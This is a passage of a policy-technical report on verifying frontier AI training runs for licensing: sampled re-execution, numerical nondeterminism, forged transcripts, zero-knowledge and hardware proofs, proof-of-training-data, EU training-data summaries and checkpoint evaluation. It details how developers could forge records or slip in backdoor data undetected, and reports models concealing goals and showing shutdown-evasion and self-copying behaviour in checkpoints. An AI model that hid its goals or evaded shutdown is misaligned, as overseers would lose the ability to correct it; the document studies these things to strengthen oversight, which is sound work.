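If a fraction f of the segments is false and the authority checks k at random, its chance of finding at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. The same formula applies to sampling network records, but each check here takes far more computation because the authority has to redo that segment's training. The table applies the formula to a run of 10,000 equal segments.

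| False segments | Segments checked | Chance of finding at least one | Share of the original compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 300 | 95% | 3% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 300 | 26% | 3% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 3,000 | 95% | 30% |
| 1 (0.01%) | 300 | 3% | 3% |

The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed because it allows for checking the same segment twice, which an inspector wouldn't do. With ten false segments, about 2,600 checks, or a quarter of the run, would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one segment were false, the authority would have to repeat 95% of the run to have the same chance of finding it.

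Checking 3% of a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 2,300 H100s could do in a month at 40% utilisation. Checking 30% in the same time would take 23,000 H100s, a cluster large enough to train a leading model.

Small changes are therefore hard to detect, and some of them matter a great deal. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger, can come from just a few training examples. The share of false segments can also be much smaller than the share of hidden training. If a developer trained for an extra week between two recorded checkpoints, only one segment would be false, however much computing that week involved. The weights would probably have moved unusually far in that segment, and the commitments would show a gap in time. An authority should look for such signs first and check those segments in addition to its random sample.

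Sampling also depends on two rules that cost almost nothing:

- The developer must commit to the transcript before anyone draws the sample, as with the network records in MIRI's design. Nguyen and colleagues describe what can go wrong if the authority draws a fixed number of segments bit by bit during the run. After the last draw, the developer knows that nobody will check the rest. They suggest deciding separately for each segment whether to check it.
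- The segments must form a chain. Each must start from the weights with which the previous one ended, and the last must end with the model that the developer submits. Otherwise the developer could submit genuine segments from one run alongside the model from another. The authority can check the whole chain by comparing commitments, without repeating any training.

Developers usually compress a model before serving it to customers, which changes the file and its commitment. The transcript would have to include that conversion as a final step so the authority could trace the model in use back to the training run.

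Nguyen and colleagues tested the sampling on models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, roughly a millionth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. They forged training records by stopping training early and filling in the rest of the record, then re-ran ten segments of each. When a tenth of the record was false, 31–49% of the forgeries passed, depending on the type of model; the predicted maximum was 35%. When half was false, none passed. The excess over the prediction was mostly due to chance in which segments were drawn, but one forgery passed because the comparison was too lenient.

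### Why honest results differ

Regulators can't require the weights to match exactly, because the same code can give slightly different numbers on different chips. Computers store decimal numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of the additions affects the total. In one common 16-bit format, adding 65,504 and −65,504 first, and then 1, gives 1. If the chip instead adds −65,504 and 1 first, the result should be −65,503, but the format can't represent that number, so the chip rounds it back to −65,504 and the total becomes 0.

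Chips add thousands of numbers in parallel and group them in different ways, so their results can differ. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short calculation whose correct result is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 returns 0.0020, and its L40S returns 0. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes. For example, platforms produce different random numbers from the same seed, and Apple's chips treat extremely small numbers as zero while Nvidia's keep them. Each difference is tiny, but it can grow during training because every step builds on the one before.

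An authority that re-executes a segment on different chips therefore has to allow some tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues measure the error as

**error = distance between the repeated and recorded end weights ÷ distance the weights moved when the segment was repeated**

An error of 0 is a perfect match. An error of 1 means the recorded weights at the end of a segment are off by as much as they should have moved during it. The tolerance was ten times the largest error found when repeating honest segments. For the image-recognition model, whose calculations were the least repeatable, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In the forgery that passed the check, the developer had computed only 35 of the segment's 50 steps, but the error was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65.

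A developer can exploit any differences the tolerance allows, so several groups have tried to remove them. The easier goal is for a run to repeat exactly on the same kind of hardware. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that forcing a fixed order of operations slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6% for short texts and 8.2% for long ones. The penalty was worse for a common way of splitting each layer of a model across the chips in a server, where settings that gave repeatable results cut communication speed by at least 64%. The researchers think this could add 6–10% to the time for a training step unless someone writes better software.

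The training software for DeepSeek-V4, a model from a leading developer, is already deterministic from end to end, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). Developers have other reasons to want determinism, such as finding bugs, so a licence that required it might meet less resistance than most inspection rules.

Identical results are harder to get on different chips, but an authority whose machines differ from the developer's would need them. *Verde* (2025) describes a library, written by the company Gensyn, of operations that always run in the same order. Gensyn used it to train OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. The run took 29.5 days on 48 H100s. Gensyn recorded a fingerprint after every step and published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone with a suitable graphics card or Apple computer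 can repeat a step and should get exactly the published result. Gensyn had to restart the run several times from earlier checkpoints, and it used the fingerprints to confirm that the repeated steps matched.

OPEN-1B shows that a developer can make a complete pretraining run checkable, but training took about five times as long as with ordinary software. The run used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 25,000 times as large. Gensyn's library is also proprietary, and an authority would want to inspect it before relying on it.

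Another approach may avoid most of the slowdown. In the 4-bit number format MXFP4, the products are so coarse that a chip can often add them without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. *CertiSum* (2026) describes software that checks whether rounding can be avoided and uses slower, exact methods when it can't. The software produced identical training results on AMD and Nvidia chips, even when the researchers changed how they divided the work between chips. Training with it was often faster than training in a 16-bit format, though 4-bit training is generally faster to begin with. If developers adopt such formats for their largest runs, the tolerance could shrink to zero.

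With zero tolerance, however, hardware faults also show up as mismatches. Chips occasionally make silent errors, about one per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours according to the studies that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite. In a run of ten million chip-hours, that is 100 to 1,000 errors. If the run had 10,000 segments and each error fell in a different one, checking 300 segments would turn up about 3 to 30 mismatches at an honest developer. MIRI warns that cheaters could pass off violations as malfunctions, but that treating every malfunction as a violation would soon destroy an agreement. It recommends testing the system for typical false alarms and agreeing beforehand on how an investigation proceeds, which would also be sensible for a licence.

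### Forged transcripts

Re-execution grew out of a method for settling who owns a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that whoever trained a model should keep its checkpoints and data order so that a verifier could repeat some of the steps between checkpoints. A thief with only the finished weights would have to fabricate these records. The method was meant to make this take at least as much computation as honest training, but researchers later constructed false records that passed some versions of the check with less computation. A later variant, proof-of-training-data, focuses on the data in the record.

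A developer trying to deceive a licensing authority is a more capable opponent than a thief, because it knows the model's true history and needs to change only the part that breaks the rules. It may also be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training. Shavit therefore defines a stricter goal, "proof of training transcript". A protocol is J-efficient if the check takes at most time J, and F-hard if no forgery method that takes less than time F will reliably pass. An authority would want a small J and an F so large that cheating isn't worth it. Shavit left finding a provably secure protocol to future research. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed testing for data and code designed to fool partial re-execution as an open problem.

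Some simple rules make forgery harder in the meantime. A developer might report one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting from fresh weights. If the starting weights have to come from a known random-number generator and a short seed, the authority can recompute them and expose the false report. The developer can also commit to its settings and data before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the run will pass through. The authority can also keep some of its tests secret. Shavit compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of not disclosing all its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

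Nguyen and colleagues tested three detectors that look for statistical signs of forgery in training logs, using records that a forger had filled in with copied and slightly altered statistics. Given one forged and one honest record, the detectors picked out the forgery at most 56% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. They did recognise some other kinds of tampering, so they may be useful for screening, but only if the developer reports its statistics truthfully.

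Reinforcement learning makes the transcript harder to produce because the model generates the data during training, so the developer can't commit to it beforehand. This step is also hard to repeat exactly. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model where changing the chips and the number of requests processed together shifted accuracy by up to nine percentage points and the length of answers by thousands of tokens. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest committing to the random seeds, so that each attempt follows exactly from the weights at that moment. They would start with tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics and code. If the model searches the web or uses other outside services during training, the transcript would also have to record their replies, because an authority could not reproduce them later.

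### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let the authority check a computation without seeing the developer's data or weights. The developer commits to the inputs, carries out the computation, and produces a small file showing that the result follows from those inputs. Checking the file takes far less work than repeating the computation. For training, the proof would show that the committed weights, data and settings led to the next committed weights. It would not show that the data was acceptable, or that the developer trained nothing else.

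Existing systems are still far from covering a frontier run:

- *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured zkLLM, which proves that a finished model processed a text correctly. For 2,048 tokens and a model with 7 billion parameters, the proof took 47.8 seconds, 249 times as long as the computation. Another system, VeriLoRA, took 44.7 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning on 64 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. This was a light form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.
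- *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for similar fine-tuning on 2,048 tokens. The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in less than a fifth of a second.
- *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers training for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Its researchers timed the individual operations on synthetic data, one example at a time, and added up the results for each model. They did not prove a complete training run.

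At 17 to 31 seconds per step, a 10,000-step fine-tuning job would take two to four days to prove, which may be acceptable for a small addition to a licensed model. Proving a pretraining run would take far longer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B in about 78 days would need more than 100,000 years to prove the run. Most of these systems also convert the model to exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed.

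Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a different design could avoid both problems. The developer would commit to the model's architecture, data and starting weights, and then to selected intermediate results at every step. Devices on the network would independently record the traffic between servers. Later, the authority would pick a step at random, and the developer would repeat it on ordinary chips and prove that only a sample of the individual calculations was correct, using the chips' own arithmetic. If 4,605 results from one large multiplication are sampled, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of all its results is about 10⁻²⁰. Catching an error in 0.1% of the results as reliably would take ten times as many samples, so this design also has difficulty catching rare changes.

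Compute limits are much easier to check under this design. If the developer trained on twice as much data as it declared, half of the steps would use data outside the committed set, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If it trained on 10% more data, the same chance would take 49 checks. The network devices could also count the training steps directly, because servers have to exchange results at each step.

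For a run like Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate that the developer's training would cost 2–10% more. Proving one complete step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost around $14,000. A mix of about 10,600 mostly small checks would cost $326,000, or about 0.3% of a $100 million training budget. These figures are calculations, apart from the slowdown on the 7-billion-parameter model. Nobody has yet produced such a proof for the full learning step of a language model in the chips' own arithmetic, and the researchers call this the riskiest milestone in their proposal. The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs across several data centres, all increasingly common at the frontier. The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years.

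### Records signed by the hardware

Attestation, such as the H100's signed statement about its software, is already on the market and costs less, but it requires trust in the chipmaker. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protected mode behind these statements covers several chips in a server and encrypts the links between them. As recently as April 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, noted that such protection did not yet work for jobs on more than one chip.

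The signature covers the software loaded at launch, so it proves only that a particular program started. The same program could train on almost any data, so the authority also needs a signed record of what the program loaded afterwards. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a system from the company EQTY in which a key signs the code and data that the machine loads for training. The developer could give auditors these records to compare with its transcript. For a large run, the records from thousands of servers would have to fit together. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for tracking how a model was made, left training across several protected machines to future work.

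Encrypting the connection between processor and chip may cause only a modest slowdown. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts it at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter model. But those figures are for using a finished model. Training across a large cluster involves much more communication, so an authority shouldn't assume the same slowdown.

A developer that owns its data centre could tamper with the chips, which is also a problem for signed usage records. In 2025, Nvidia did not claim that its protection could withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Shavit expects most such attacks to damage the chip visibly, so random inspections would deter them. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company can guard the hardware, so signed records are more convincing.

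Petrie and colleagues propose a stronger version for future chips. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and observe everything that goes in or out. It could combine records from many chips into a single signed claim, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of FLOP. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its keys. The processor could also block a large job that lacked a valid licence. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom chips for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

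Hardware protection and re-execution can also be combined. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes this because many older AI chips have no protection, and training a large model entirely inside a protected ordinary processor is often impractical. In its design, the unprotected chips do the heavy computation, and a small protected processor repeats random samples of it.

### Where to repeat the run

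Rerunning training segments requires the full training data, code and checkpoints, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit therefore proposes a "trusted cluster" with no outside connection, much like the isolated facility in MIRI's design. The cluster would check the developer's files against the earlier commitments, rerun the chosen segments, test the transcript against the licence, and report whether the transcript passed.

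Such a site would need enough chips, and they would have to be the same type as the developer's unless the training software gives identical results on different hardware. Hawkeye partly removes the need for matching chips with software that reproduces the matrix multiplications of three generations of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. The developer doesn't have to change how it trains. The results matched the chips' exactly in every test, but matrix multiplication is only one part of a training step, and ordinary processors are slow.

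The site also needs a great deal of storage. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. If the optimiser's state is stored as it was for OPEN-1B, a full checkpoint takes up about 4 terabytes, and 10,000 checkpoints take up about 40 petabytes. Nguyen and colleagues reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by drawing the sample at intervals during the run and deleting the unsampled checkpoints. If training is exactly repeatable, the developer could instead keep fewer checkpoints and recreate the missing ones when the authority asks for them, though this takes more computing.

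Both sides must also trust the equipment. The developer needs to know that its weights can't leak, and the authority needs to know that the developer can't rig the result. MIRI's design assumes two hostile states that will never trust the same chip. In it, fast but untrusted machines repeat the work, while much simpler devices compare the results and control what information leaves. Several devices of different origin do the same calculation, and guards watch the building. A national authority and a domestic company could probably use a simpler arrangement, such as the authority's own machines in a sealed room at the developer's data centre.

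MIRI wants verification to cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%. Repeating 3% of a run could meet the 10% target, but repeating 30% could not.

As of late 2026, no one appears to have built a site like this for frontier training. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed even small trusted clusters among the infrastructure still to be built. OPEN-1B comes closest to a working audit, and it avoids the secrecy problem because Gensyn published everything. Shavit suggested that companies could start by publishing commitments to the transcripts of their large runs and helping one another verify them. That would test the method before any law depended on it. The developers would also have to keep the transcripts, since nobody can re-execute a segment from a commitment alone.

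## Finding out what the training data contained

Repeating part of a run can show that the recorded data produced the recorded weights, but not whether the licence allowed that data. Suppose a licence forbids training on laboratory protocols for dangerous pathogens. To enforce that ban, an authority has to find out what was in trillions of words of text and whether the developer has handed over all of it. This requires establishing four facts, each of which needs its own evidence.

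| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | Crawling and download logs, corroborated by sellers' contracts and websites' visitor logs |
| Did the developer have a right to use it? | Licences and opt-out records, read in the light of copyright and privacy law |
| Does it include barred material? | A search of the data itself, or tests of the model on particular texts |
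| Is the declared data all of it? | Commitments made before training, re-execution, and checks for undeclared training |

Whether a developer had a right to its data is partly a legal question, and the law is unsettled. The US Justice Department told a New York court that AI training is fair use, as Constantin reported in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (2026). European copyright law has an exception that allows text and data mining unless the owner opts out. Privacy law applies separately, and draft guidelines from the EU's data protection board confirm that it covers web scraping, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026). An authority concerned with safety could leave these disputes to the courts.

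Courts also need to know where training data came from. A press publisher, Like Company, sued Google in Hungary over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance. Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court that the questions about training were hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). A publisher can't look through Google's training files to check, although it can read the chatbot's answers.

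### What developers have to publish

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what that means. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, but the level of detail depends on the source:

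- For each type of content, such as text or images, the developer ticks one of three size ranges. The highest for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens". The developer doesn't have to disclose the mix of sources.
- It names every large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public datasets it used for that type of content.
- For websites it crawled, it names the crawler, gives the collection period and lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
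- For data licensed from rightsholders, it states only whether it has such agreements and for which types of content. It names other private datasets only if they are publicly known.
- It names the general-purpose models on the market that generated synthetic data, and gives some information about any other models it used for this.
- It describes user data and all remaining sources in general terms.

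The Commission wrote the template mainly to help people exercise their rights, such as copyright. The template has a field for how developers remove illegal content, but none for content that is legal but dangerous, as a virology paper can be. The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the data.

Article 91 lets the Commission request fuller documentation of the data and its filtering, but that documentation only describes the data. An authority would need the files themselves to search for pathogen protocols, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give it those files.

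### The summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and dated 2 September, the day before the model went on the European market. OpenAI ticks the highest size range for text, images, audio and video. That range has no upper limit, so OpenAI would tick the same box for 15 trillion training tokens as for 150 trillion, and an authority can't use the range to check the training compute.

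OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and doesn't specify which of the archive's many versions it used. It also reports using public datasets of images, audio and video, but names none. Under the 3% rule, leaving out those names would be correct only if OpenAI had used at least 34 public datasets of each kind, all of them small.

The Commission's template calls for domain names like "example.com", but OpenAI lists types of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". The Commission may have encouraged this, because its notice uses the phrase "summarised narrative form". OpenAI gives the crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, although the company was founded in December 2015. Either the oldest pages came from someone else's crawl, or the dates refer to something other than the crawling.

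OpenAI chose "other" rather than "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had licensed data from rightsholders, and described "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives. It answered some other questions clearly, saying that it used conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' settings, and that it collected some data as late as 6 August 2026.

A rightsholder would learn from the summary which crawler to block, and a safety inspector would learn that OpenAI filtered the data for "quality and safety", but not what it removed or by what criteria. The inspector could reasonably use the summary as a starting point for questions, but couldn't tell from it whether the data contained a particular kind of dangerous material.

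Other developers' summaries have similar gaps. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents 242 measures for grading them, but found only five summaries to grade in January. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that by August there were 39, and that none named the specific websites the developer had crawled. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now covers 80 summaries and lists 46 models that seem to lack a required one. The lab gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The French company Pleias got an A+ for both, so the template does allow an informative summary.

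These grades measure how clear and complete a summary is. Outsiders can't compare a summary with the training data, so even one graded A+ is declared evidence. The tracker also reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance with the summary rules.

### Proof-of-training-data

An authority with access to the training transcript can do much better. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. Theirs combines a commitment made before training with a test for what the model has recently learned:

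1. Before training, the developer computes a cryptographic fingerprint of every example in the dataset. It combines these with a random number of its choice and fingerprints the result. This gives the run's random seed.
2. Publicly known generators turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer sets aside the last examples in that order and doesn't train on them.
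3. The developer trains the model, saves checkpoints, and later gives the authority the transcript.
4. The authority recomputes the seed from the data and checks that the starting weights and the data order follow from it.
5. For each checkpoint, the authority takes about 1% of the examples that the developer supposedly used just before it, and tests whether the model has recently learned them.
6. The authority re-executes any segments that look suspicious, plus a few random ones.

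The seed depends on the declared dataset, so if the developer later removed one barred document, the seed would change and produce a completely different data order. The existing checkpoints would still show traces of the old order. Committing to the data in advance also keeps the developer from designing examples that push the weights towards a model it already has.

The fifth step relies on temporary overfitting. Each update adjusts the weights to suit the latest examples, so for a while the model predicts those examples better than similar text it hasn't seen. Later updates gradually wear the advantage away. Choi and colleagues measure it as

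**memorisation = average error on the set-aside examples − error on this example**

The authority calculates this at the checkpoints before and after the segment in which the developer claims to have used the example. If the claim is true, memorisation should jump between the two. One test compares the jumps for a sample of these examples with the median jump for examples from the whole dataset. If the declared order were false, about half of the sampled examples would exceed the median, and the probability that at least 65 out of 100 would do so is about 0.2%.

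Another test estimates how much of the declared data the developer skipped. It uses a cutoff chosen so that 10% of the set-aside examples have jumps below it. Skipped examples should behave like set-aside ones, so if the developer skipped half of a segment, at least 5% of the segment's declared examples should fall below that cutoff. If only 1% do, the developer can have skipped at most about 10% of the segment.

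Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. They also used published checkpoints from Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of research models whose exact data order is public. They then simulated several kinds of cheating.

| Deception | Result |
|---|---|
| Joining the records of two different runs | The weights jumped at the join, and the model had no memory of the data before it |
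| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | The usual memorisation pattern was missing, even in a 1% sample |
| Skipping 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | The test told even small omissions from honest training on GPT-2, but gave no tight limit for the smallest Pythia model |
| Adding undeclared data to a segment | The memorisation test found nothing; the weights moved unusually far, and re-execution exposed the addition |

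The memorisation tests used about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting re-execution. The effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for frontier runs, but weaker near the end of training, when the weights change more slowly. The experiments show that the patterns differ between honest and false records, but don't provide detection and false-alarm rates that an authority could write into a rule.

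The last row of the table matters most for a safety licence. A developer has a reason to hide barred data, but the authority can't test for memorisation of a text it doesn't know about. It has to rely on checking for unusual weight changes and on re-execution. In the GPT-2 experiment, these revealed an addition of computer code equal to 5% of one segment. A developer could try to avoid the unusual weight change by leaving out as much declared data as it adds, but the omission test might then catch it. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition in a few segments would escape their checks, as would the small additions that can create a backdoor.

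Later research has used a related effect to trace a finished model back to its training run. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the finding that models memorize data from late in training better than data from early on. It tests whether the probabilities a model assigns to training examples correlate with their order in the run. The test covered more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, another open model family, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, a correlation that strong would arise by chance at most about once in 100 million times.

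An authority that knew the order in which a licensed run used its training data could check whether a model on sale descended from that run, without needing the model's weights. The test wouldn't reveal what else the developer had added.

Future chips might also be able to report verifiably what data a training run used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this among several properties that chips could report, but it describes a research agenda, not a working product. Nobody appears to have published a test of the full proof-of-training-data procedure on a frontier model.

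### Guessing from the finished model

Without the transcript, an authority can try membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest method measures how well the model predicts the text. An unusually low error suggests that the model was trained on it, but a text full of stock phrases can also produce a low error.

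Membership inference works poorly on large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues tested several versions on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and most did barely better than guessing. In 2025, Hayes and colleagues tried a method that takes much more computation, training many comparison models with and without the texts being tested. In practical settings, it ranked a random training text above a random text from outside the training data less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

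*Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, attributes the weak results of membership inference to how developers train. They use enormous datasets and large batches, and show the model most texts only a few times, so a single text leaves little trace. Choi and colleagues' test works better because it compares checkpoints from just before and just after the model saw the data, and averages over many examples. Membership inference usually tests one text using only the final model, perhaps months of training after the model saw that text.

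Even when a model reproduces a long passage word for word, the passage may not have been in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows ChatGPT exactly reproducing a *Star Trek* quotation that was probably in its training data and some original prose that was not. The paper therefore recommends running the same procedure on comparable texts that the model can't have seen. If the procedure succeeds just as often on those texts, reproducing the passage is no evidence of memorisation.

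### Why absence is harder to prove

An authority can prove that a barred document was in the training data with one good piece of evidence, such as a copy in the developer's files or a long, distinctive passage that the model reproduces far more readily than comparable unseen texts. Proving that the document was absent is harder, because the authority would have to rule out every place where the document could have entered the run.

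Suppose an authority thinks there is a 10% chance that a protocol was in the training data, and it has a test that detects 20% of the texts that were included and wrongly flags 1% of those that weren't. A positive result would raise the probability from 10% to 69%. A negative result would lower it only to about 8%, because the test misses 80% of the included texts.

Searching the declared data is more reliable, and a computer can quickly find exact copies of known documents. Translations, paraphrases and documents that nobody has listed are harder to find. For those, the authority would need software that recognises the subject, and would have to accept some errors because there is too much data for people to read. One person reading the 15.6 trillion tokens behind Llama 3.1 405B at 250 words a minute would need about 90,000 years.

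Even a perfect search covers only the data that the developer handed over. If a developer secretly added 10,000 pathogen protocols of 10,000 tokens each to a run of that size, they would make up less than 0.001% of the data. If the run had 10,000 equal segments, all the protocols would fit into one of them and increase its data by about 6%. An authority that re-executed 300 random segments would have a 3% chance of including that one. Looking for an unusual change in the weights, like the one in the GPT-2 experiment, might work better, but nobody knows whether such a change would stand out in a frontier run.

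A licence could make inspection easier by listing the data a developer may use rather than the data it may not. The authority would approve a committed dataset, and training on any other data would breach the licence, whatever its subject. Inspectors would still have to find an undeclared file, but they would no longer have to recognise every dangerous document in it.

### Synthetic data, contractors and training environments

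Synthetic data can contain barred knowledge even when it includes no barred documents. An older model trained on pathogen protocols could write new explanations of the same methods, and a search for the original protocols would miss these explanations. The authority would need to know which model wrote the data, what prompts it received and what it was trained on.

The template partly covers this. Developers should link to the summaries of the models that generated the data, and describe the training data of models not on the market where this is needed to prevent circumvention of the disclosure rules. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources for GPT-6 Astra, but doesn't link to their summaries. It also used "specialized internal and third-party models", which it neither names nor describes in any detail. The AI Accountability Lab found a summary for the Luna version of GPT-5.6,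 but not for the Sol or Terra versions. Someone relying on public documents may therefore be unable to trace the data beyond the model that generated it.

Models are also becoming more involved in training one another. OpenAI said other models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If the developer kept the weights, prompts and random seeds used to generate synthetic data, an authority could regenerate a sample to confirm where the data came from. It would still have to investigate what the generating model was trained on.

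Developers also pay contractors to write examples. OpenAI's summary covers this in two sentences, which mention "experienced professionals" who created data representing knowledge work. An invoice would help confirm that OpenAI bought something, but not what the data contained. Contractors could help more with verification than most suppliers, because they are separate companies that once had the files. A licence could require them to keep copies, or at least to submit a commitment to the authority on delivery. Inspectors could then check whether the developer's copy matched. They would also need to ask how the contractor produced the examples, since its staff may have used a chatbot.

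Choi and colleagues' procedure doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data during training. The developer does have the training environments beforehand, each made up of a task, the tools for attempting it and a scoring program. The EU template mentions human and AI feedback in reinforcement learning, but has no field for environments or scoring programs.

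A training environment can also teach a model a dangerous skill without any dangerous text. If a model is rewarded each time it breaks into a simulated network, it may discover techniques that appear in none of its documents. An authority would have to inspect the environments and scoring programs, find out how often the developer used each one, and read a sample of the attempts. The developer could commit to the environments before training, but not to the attempts.

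### What verified data reveals about risk

Suppose a licence requires a developer to remove cyberattack material from its training data, and the authority confirms the removal. The model scores 80% on a hacking test. It would have scored 90% without the removal, and the developer's previous model scored 30%.

In this invented case, the removal doubles the share of the test that the model fails. But the model keeps 50 of the 60 percentage points it would have gained over its predecessor. The developer has fully met the condition, and the new model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

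Hacking ability is probably hard to remove by filtering the training data. It draws on programming, knowledge of networks and patient problem-solving, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for ordinary software work.

Filtering may work better for specialised facts that a model can't easily work out. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge and did no worse on unrelated tasks. They also resisted relearning it during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. But they could still use the information if it appeared in the prompt. A filtered model with web access might look it up, and the EU summary doesn't have to cover material that a model only consults while in use.

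Verified data can help an authority decide what to test, but a clean dataset doesn't prove that a model is safe. If the records show that the model practiced for thousands of hours in simulated networks, evaluators should test its hacking skills early and thoroughly. If the developer removed virology papers, evaluators should test what the model can do when given those papers.

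## Access to checkpoints during and after the run

With checkpoints, evaluators can start testing a model before training ends. If they know what went into the model, they can test for the skills it may have picked up. They can also compare a series of checkpoints to learn things about the run that they couldn't learn from the finished model.

A model that conceals its goals may be easier to catch halfway through training, before it has learned when to conceal them. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party training run assessments* (2026) accepts in principle that only the released model can harm anyone, so it doesn't matter if an early checkpoint often used slurs as long as the released model never does. But Apollo, which tests models for deception, points out that this reasoning works only for faults that testers can easily find in the finished model.

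### What the finished model no longer shows

A few developers of open models publish their intermediate checkpoints, and researchers have used them to find out when skills appear. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested about 20 checkpoints from each of several models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks such as copying a word or naming a country's currency. For each task, they noted the first checkpoint at which the model reached a fixed accuracy. The models reached it on the tasks in a similar order, with copying first and multi-step arithmetic late. The average correlation between models was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. The orders did not agree in the same way when the pass mark was a share of each model's best score, so an authority would have to choose its pass marks carefully.

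Knowing when a skill appeared helps inspectors find its source. If a model fails a hacking test at one checkpoint and passes it at the next, they can start with the data and training environments used between the two.

Checkpoints can also show behaviour that later training hid or removed. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested 16 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think on the same 76 scenarios for power-seeking behaviour, such as evading shutdown or self-copying. The model showed such behaviour in 25.0% of its answers after fine-tuning on chosen examples, 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, and 11.8% at release. Someone who tested only the first and last of these three checkpoints would have seen an improvement and missed the peak.

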